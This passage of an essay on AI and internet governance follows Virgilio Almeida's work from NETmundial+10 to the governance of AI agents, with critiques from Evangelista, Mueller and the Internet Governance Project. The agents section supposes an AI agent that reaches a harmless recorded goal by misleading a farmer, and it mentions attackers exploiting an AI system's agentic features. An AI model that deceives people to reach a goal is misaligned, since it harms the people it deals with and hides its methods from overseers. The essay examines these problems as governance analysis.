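Publishing error rates is more cost-effective, but certification has the larger net benefit if each error does $25,000 of harm, because it prevents 1,000 more errors for an extra $20 million, or $20,000 each. If each error does $15,000 of harm, publishing error rates also has the larger net benefit. The calculation does not determine how much harm an error does, so the disagreement about values that Gasser and Almeida described in 2017 becomes a disagreement about that figure.

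Counting the errors requires access to the hospitals' records and the company's software, and Almeida's YouTube researchers lacked that kind of access. The criteria also don't account for who benefits. A program could make fewer errors overall while treating black patients as badly as before.

They also leave out participation, although the same essay names it as a principle of good governance along with accountability, transparency and integrity. A process can include everyone without changing anything. In the survey after NETmundial, people answered questions about the drafting and the balance between sectors, so their answers cannot show whether the final statement changed how any government or company behaved.

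### The objection from unequal power

Evangelista likes the book but says that Filgueiras and Almeida do not deal specifically with unequal power, which he considers a central problem of multistakeholder governance. Participants have very different resources. He writes that many civil society organisations in the European Union now take money from, and lobby for, the technology companies they are supposed to watch. The same company may then influence both the business seat and the civil society seat at a meeting.

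In their introduction, Filgueiras and Almeida describe governance as a set of power relations and argue that control over information now gives companies the influence that control over physical goods once did. Evangelista's narrower complaint concerns what would stop the stronger participants from dominating the bodies that the book recommends.

Polycentric governance partly protects against corporate capture, since a company that captures one body has not captured the rest. But it can also make the problem worse, because a large company can send staff to ten forums while a small charity may struggle to attend two. The company can also choose whichever forum suits it best.

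No sector has a majority on CGI.br, and Almeida avoided votes during his five years as chair. "They separate people and create groups," he told Pesquisa FAPESP, and he found that people accept negotiated decisions for longer. Consensus protects weak groups from being outvoted, but it also protects strong ones, so a company that is happy with the present situation can delay change by withholding its agreement.

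Almeida also said in the interview that most companies want rules, because rules create security. In 2015 he watched the heads of Facebook, Google and other firms question President Rousseff. They asked what they would be allowed to do, and none of them asked about incentives to invest in Brazil. This is good evidence that companies want clear rules, but weaker evidence that they will accept rules that cost them money.

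Gasser and Almeida come closest to an answer in their 2022 article, which proposes that universities and other public interest organisations offer guidance and residencies to reduce "information gaps and resource asymmetries". This would help a charity or a small country understand a technical proposal, but it would not help them stop a company from blocking it. Gasser and Almeida also want business to support the investment, so the universities could end up with the conflicts of interest that Evangelista describes. Public funding, disclosure of who pays each participant, and a ban on late changes that some groups have not seen would address his point more directly.

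Inequality between countries is harder to fix by giving each sector seats. In the interview, Almeida used the term "data colonialism" to describe companies taking data from poorer countries, which lack the technology to use it themselves. He also said Facebook concentrated most of its moderation features on five English-speaking countries. A national committee in a small country could balance its sectors perfectly and still have little influence on either practice.

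### Can people share what a company can lock away?

Another objection concerns the commons. Ostrom sorted goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether it is hard to keep people out.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resources, such as fisheries | Public goods, such as weather forecasts |
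| **Easy to keep people out** | Private goods, such as food | Toll or club goods, such as theatres |

The conference presentation *Digital Enclosures and Commons Solutions* classes digital data as a club good, because copying a file takes nothing from anyone else and whoever holds it can lock it away. The presentation notes that this challenges the use of commons theory. A fishery needs limits on how much people take, but with a club good the likelier problem is that the owner shuts out people who could have used it at almost no extra cost. The obvious remedies for that are access rights and competition law.

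One reply is that data is only part of what Filgueiras and Almeida mean by the digital world. The information environment as a whole is more like a fishery, because liars are hard to keep out and their lies make it less useful to everyone else. Another reply comes from Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess, which Garrido-Merchán uses. Copying a dataset does not wear it out, but people must still clean it, document it and defend its licence. Their time is limited, and the dataset decays if nobody contributes.

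Neither reply covers a privately owned AI model. A company keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, on its own servers and sells access through an interface. It can cut off any customer, which makes the weights a club good. The computing time each answer requires is a private good, since a chip processing one request cannot process another.

Garrido-Merchán's more ambitious answer is to define a commons by who holds the right to decide. A company makes a governance choice when it offers a closed interface or releases its weights, and a community could make that choice instead. Excludability does not rule this out, just as a housing cooperative can lock its front door and still be run by its members. But the argument only shows that a model could become a commons. By the same definition, a model controlled by one company is not a commons now. A company is unlikely to give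 up that control voluntarily, so a state would probably have to force it to, which is hard to reconcile with "neither more state".

If the company releases the weights, they become a public good, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. This widens access, but a community can no longer expel a member who misuses the model, which undermines Ostrom's principles on boundaries and penalties. Running a large model also takes computing power that few organisations own. Garrido-Merchán accepts that open weights on privately controlled computers leave power concentrated. BLOOM, a language model, is closer to a commons, because a research collaboration trained it on a publicly funded supercomputer and released it under an open licence.

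Ostrom's theory applies more easily to the shared resources a private model uses and affects than to the model itself. Data centres draw on the same electricity grids and water supplies as their neighbours, and a model's output enters the same information environment as everyone else's. Local authorities, grid operators, courts and users can make rules for these resources while the model remains private property.

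## From NETmundial+10 to AI agents, 2023–2026

In April 2024 Almeida returned to São Paulo for the opening of NETmundial+10, which CGI.br organised to mark ten years since the first meeting. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening remarks* (2024), he said the principles of 2014 still applied and gave a context for governing AI. But he called principles only a starting point, of little help to an organisation without governance practices to put them into effect. He hoped multistakeholder discussion could now produce concrete measures for specific problems.

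He also said that NETmundial had treated everyone equally when it made decisions. Participants did have an equal chance to speak, but they did not have an equal say in the final edit. Because the 2024 meeting was mainly about procedure, it was a chance to fix this.

### The São Paulo Guidelines

The organisers first ran an online consultation, which drew 154 contributions in the first half of April. Its questionnaire, which appears in the final report of NETmundial+10 (2024), asked people to rate two explanations for the persistent difficulty of digital issues: that policy discussions leave out relevant stakeholders, and that stakeholders have different interests, priorities and values. These call for different remedies, because including more stakeholders helps those who were left out, but people with opposed interests may still disagree after years of discussion.

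The statement adopted by NETmundial+10 (2024) covers inclusion in much more detail than conflicting interests. Participants reaffirmed ten principles for governance processes from 2014, admitted that nobody had fully implemented them, and added the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which comprise 13 guidelines and a recommended order of work. An organiser should define the issue, identify the people it affects, consult them, publish a draft, and revise it after comments. The organiser should also report how it considered the comments and give its reasons. Such a rule would have required the committee that made the late edits in 2014 to explain them.

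The first guideline asks organisers to be mindful of power imbalances and to give participants the information, resources and skills they need to take part. Elsewhere the statement calls for a realistic analysis of power differences "between and within" stakeholder groups. Differences within groups are easy to miss. A global platform and a ten-person software firm both count as business, so a committee with four seats for business may give them all to global platforms.

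All these measures strengthen the weaker participants. The 13 guidelines put no limit on what the stronger ones may do, which was Evangelista's worry. They call for a way to resolve conflicts but don't describe one.

The guidelines are not binding. The participants asked the Internet Governance Forum to look after them and suggested that it might later develop ways to measure whether anyone applies them. Until it does, the guidelines will be hard to use for one of their stated purposes, exposing processes that are multistakeholder only in name.

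The participants also worried about the number of forums. Parallel discussions bring in more perspectives, but they can reach conflicting results, and people from poorer countries find it hard to follow them all. In their statement, the participants asked the Internet Governance Forum to coordinate these discussions, with more money and staff.

### Algorithms that make the rules

Meanwhile, Almeida's own work was moving away from the design of meetings. In the book *Algorithmic Institutionalism* (Oxford University Press), he, Filgueiras and the political scientist Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça argue that algorithms are becoming institutions. Political scientists use that word for the written or unwritten rules that people create to deal with collective problems and that then shape how everyone behaves. An electoral system, for example, determines how votes turn into seats, and parties and voters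 adjust their strategies to it.

Similarly, a video platform's recommendation system determines which videos people are likely to see, so video makers change their titles, length and tone to suit it, and viewers form their picture of the world from the resulting videos. In a March 2024 talk, summarised in TU Wien DIGHUM's *Algorithmic Institutionalism* (2024), Almeida described algorithms as sets of rules that shape norms and environments for both humans and machines. His other examples came from public security and government platforms.

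This changes the comparison with the internet, because the 2017 layered model placed algorithms in the technical layer, as things for people to regulate, while the book also treats them as a source of rules. The three authors argue that democratic institutions earn their legitimacy because people authorise them to decide and can hold them to account afterwards. Algorithms with large public effects usually lack both this authorisation and this accountability. A balanced committee that writes principles for AI would not fix this if a company could still change its ranking system overnight without asking anyone.

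Almeida and his co-authors want to bring algorithms under democratic control, as societies have done with other powerful institutions. This would take a network of different oversight bodies that includes the citizens whom high-risk algorithms affect, as well as experts and governments. They do not consider self-regulation by companies sufficient.

The concept suits some algorithms better than others. When a bank's program refuses a loan, it applies a rule the bank made. Calling the program an institution adds little and might distract from the bank's responsibility. Recommendation systems are a stronger case, because millions of people adapt to rules they cannot read and that nobody outside the company approved.

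Almeida has since emphasized the companies more. In a November 2025 talk at the University of São Paulo, published in proceedings by NIC.br, the executive arm of CGI.br, he treated digital platforms themselves as algorithmic institutions. He drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who distinguish inclusive institutions, which spread power and opportunity, from extractive ones, which concentrate them. He said today's platforms are closer to the extractive kind.

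### Why the rules come late

In the same talk, Almeida gave several reasons why governing platforms and AI is hard. Technology changes faster than democratic legislatures can act. Facebook had perhaps eight to ten million users in Brazil around 2012 or 2013, and he thinks it would have been much easier to regulate then, before large economic and political interests formed around it. But hardly anyone foresaw its role in elections.

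This example counts against the suggestion he and Gasser made in 2017 that states legislate for AI applications once these were mature. By the time Facebook was mature, it was powerful enough to resist regulation. A legislature that waits may no longer be able to regulate at all, though it may regulate the wrong thing if it acts early.

In 2025 Almeida argued for "tentative governance", meaning provisional rules that authorities keep adjusting. He cited the rules on AI in campaign advertising that Brazil's electoral court set for the 2024 municipal elections, and said that the platforms had complied. This approach suits an electoral court, which has a narrow subject, legal authority and a fixed deadline. Rules for AI in hiring or medicine have no such deadline, and a company could fairly complain about having to redesign its product each time a rule changes.

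He also named national sovereignty as a difficulty, because platforms control the digital spaces where a state's citizens meet, even though the state controls its territory. He recalled that the social network X refused to keep a legal representative in Brazil, although Brazilian law required one. X gave way only after heavy political pressure and a court order, which no multistakeholder forum could have issued.

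Brazil also lacks computing infrastructure and specialised workers. If society stays passive, he said, control of AI will remain with four or five American companies and one or two Chinese ones. He argued that regulation need not stifle innovation, since the aviation and medicines industries are heavily regulated and have kept innovating. These examples do not show that every rule is harmless.

He still wanted to build on CGI.br. He drew on Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance to imagine a system without a single regulator, in which a committee like CGI.br would work alongside sectoral agencies and other participants. In 2022 he had warned against reusing old forms of governance out of habit. The 2025 proposal partly avoids this, because the committee would be one centre among several. He did not say which decisions the committee would make and which the agencies would make.

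### When software acts for people

Most of these difficulties apply to social media as much as to AI, but Almeida treats software's new ability to act as specific to recent AI. In 2025 he held the Oscar Sala chair at the University of São Paulo, which comes from a 2020 agreement between the university and CGI.br, and chose the governance of AI agents as its theme. The call for researchers, IEA-USP's *Chamada 2025 de Pesquisadores da Cátedra Oscar Sala* (2025), explains that an agent, unlike a language model on its own, can directly affect operations without a person stepping in.

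The programme planned for up to 20 researchers to meet from March to December. The topics included legal liability for harm, how agents behave, how people behave towards them, and whether agents deserve moral or legal consideration. The conditions of poorer countries were central to the programme. The multistakeholder model had a limited role, in which governments, companies and social organisations would use it to align standards and share good practice.

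In February 2026, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça extended the theory of their book in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*. They argue that an agent is both an institution and an actor. Suppose a supermarket chain uses an agent to buy vegetables. The agent's software contains rules about which farms qualify and what price is acceptable, and farmers have to adapt to those rules. It also negotiates and places the orders. If a farm uses its own agent, the two programs may produce a contract that neither business intended, and each business can blame the other's software.

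Human oversight is also slow. Auditors who check records every few months cannot stop an agent that makes thousands of purchases in an hour. People therefore often propose more software, such as systems that identify, register and license agents, or programs that monitor them. Almeida and colleagues object that each added layer of automated control leaves less room for human judgement. They want people to define and record an agent's objectives, so that responsibility can be traced to someone, and to keep leading audits.

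Their own mix of measures includes automated systems that enhance accountability, so they don't reject automated controls altogether. But they leave unclear how to divide the work between these systems and people. In the supermarket case, a program could halt the agent as soon as its orders passed a limit, while people set the limit, examined what went wrong and decided who should pay. People would then make the important choices without having to read every order.

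Recording objectives also has limits. The supermarket might record a harmless objective, "buy tomatoes at the lowest price", which the agent then achieves by misleading a farmer. The record shows who set the goal but not who should answer for the method. Criminals will also not record their true objectives, which is a problem in cases like the one that opens the essay, where attackers exploited the agentic features of one of Anthropic's AI systems. The companies that build agents therefore have to take much of the responsibility, and Almeida and colleagues ask them to monitor and control how their agents behave.

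They prefer local experiments to large multistakeholder councils for governing agents. The people concerned would help design and test systems in sandboxes, which are controlled, supervised settings for trying out a technology. Their example is GovAI, an Australian government platform where public employees develop and test AI tools. A government can learn a lot from such a sandbox about the tools it uses, but it gains much less influence over an agent that a foreign company sells directly to its citizens.

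This differs considerably from the global committee that Almeida and Gasser suggested in 2017. It also leaves a coordination problem, because the essay describes today's AI governance as already polycentric and as a weak patchwork without a centre. Adding more centres will not be enough if the existing ones have produced a weak system.

### The argument over stretching the model

The Internet Governance Project, an academic group at Georgia Tech, thought NETmundial+10 showed that the multistakeholder idea could no longer guide digital policy. It criticised the organisers for hand-picking committee members and making participants apply to attend. The chair and co-chairs of the main committee were four Latin Americans and two Europeans. The lack of anyone from North America, Asia or Africa was a serious fault in a meeting about inclusion.

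Other complaints are weaker. The statement mentions the 154 contributions and the final report has a long chapter of results, yet the group said that the consultation had left no trace, with no compilation of results and no mention in the final document. The group also accused the participants of imagining a world without disparities of power, although the first guideline is about those disparities. Its complaint that the participants neglected conflicts of interest is stronger. People join negotiations over rules because they have something to gain or lose, and better dialogue will not always change that.

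The quarrel is partly over the word "multistakeholder." For the Internet Governance Project, it meant that non-state bodies such as ICANN ran their own affairs and kept governments from taking over. NETmundial+10 asked intergovernmental processes to admit other participants, which in the group's view erased the distinction between multistakeholder and intergovernmental governance. Almeida, by contrast, always counted the state as a stakeholder, because governments sit on CGI.br.

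The group's more useful challenge is to ask what a body governs, how it can make anyone comply, and who is represented. Regional internet registries have clear answers. They govern address numbers only as far as needed to keep each one unique. If a network is missing from the registry, other networks will not send traffic to it, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. The registries' members, the organisations that hold addresses, vote.

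A committee for AI would have no comparable power over a company, because an AI model works without being registered. A state could create such power, for example by letting only registered agents make payments, but it would then come from the law. The dispute with X supports the same conclusion. Almeida's later proposals partly reflect this, because they combine national laws with professional standards and collaborative norms, though they cover representation in less detail.

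Milton Mueller, who co-founded the Internet Governance Project, goes further and doubts that AI is a single thing that anyone could govern. In the abstract of his paper *It's just distributed computing*, reproduced by The Living Library, he describes a digital ecosystem of data, computing power, networks and software, and treats AI as a general capability of that system. He maps five proposals for governing AI onto these four parts and concludes that real authority over AI capabilities would require control of all four, which would amount to controlling computing as a whole. He would rather regulate specific applications of machine learning. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he also rejects "AI" as a useful name for what people are trying to govern.

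His argument is strong against a plan to stop a capability from spreading anywhere in the world, but weaker against more modest rules. A legislature can require the developers of the largest models to test them and report accidents without controlling every network and dataset. Agents also make it harder to regulate by application. One agent may read a person's medical letters, book transport and pay the bill in a single task, so the rules for health, travel and banking all apply. When many applications run on the same model, each regulator would have to discover the same flaw separately.

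Mueller and Almeida both now have little faith in a large council for all of AI and prefer decisions made closer to particular uses. They differ over who should decide. The Internet Governance Project wants people to ask first which choices can be left to markets, whereas Almeida and his co-authors want the public to take part in designing the systems.

In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) defends the internet precedent and begins by describing AI as a new front in a geopolitical contest. Such rivalry makes agreement harder, but it does not rule out borrowing from internet governance, since NETmundial itself grew out of a dispute between states over surveillance. Some borrowing was already under way. The Internet Governance Forum's *The Policy Network on AI (PNAI) draft report* (2023) describes a group within the Forum that studied AI policies from around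 the world and offered its findings to the UN's negotiations on digital cooperation. Internet institutions can therefore host discussions about AI, though getting companies to act on the results is harder.

### Who has a seat in newer arrangements

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other stakeholders meet to discuss policy. Together they could do some of what Almeida and Gasser wanted from a curator of global principles. But states choose the experts, and neither body can give orders to companies. Other groups can give their views, as NETmundial+10 recommended, but they don't have an equal share in the decisions.

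Companies are also organising on their own. According to Lawfare, the Linux Foundation announced an Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to develop shared tools and standards for AI agents. Its members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cloudflare. The new foundation's task resembles that of the engineers who write internet standards. If its members decide how agents identify themselves or what they record, they will be making choices in which Almeida wants the public to have a say.

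Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is closer to his polycentric model. It grew out of the work of a commission of jurists that included Laura Schertel Mendes and Danilo Doneda, with whom he wrote the 2023 article *On the Development of AI Governance Frameworks*. Under the version that the Senate passed in December 2024, the data protection authority coordinates a system in which sectoral regulators keep responsibility for their own fields. A special committee in the Chamber of Deputies then took up the bill. According to the Chamber's summary, one hearing there dealt with national control over data and the role of state-owned technology companies.

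CGI.br's network already helps to monitor AI in Brazil. NIC.br (2025) describes the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory, which tracks the progress and impact of AI initiatives as part of the government's national AI plan. Cetic.br, a research centre within NIC.br, advises the federal government on studying its own use of AI, according to the centre's *Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Executive Branch*. Such work could supply the measurements that Almeida called for in 2019, but it gives CGI.br no power over the systems it helps to study.

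Several bodies also share some of the government's own practice, as when five agencies built an online platform to help public bodies buy AI. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lists Brazil as one of only 15 countries, out of 135, with both a policy and a government initiative on AI procurement. A public buyer can refuse to sign a contract, which gives it leverage over suppliers that a committee lacks.
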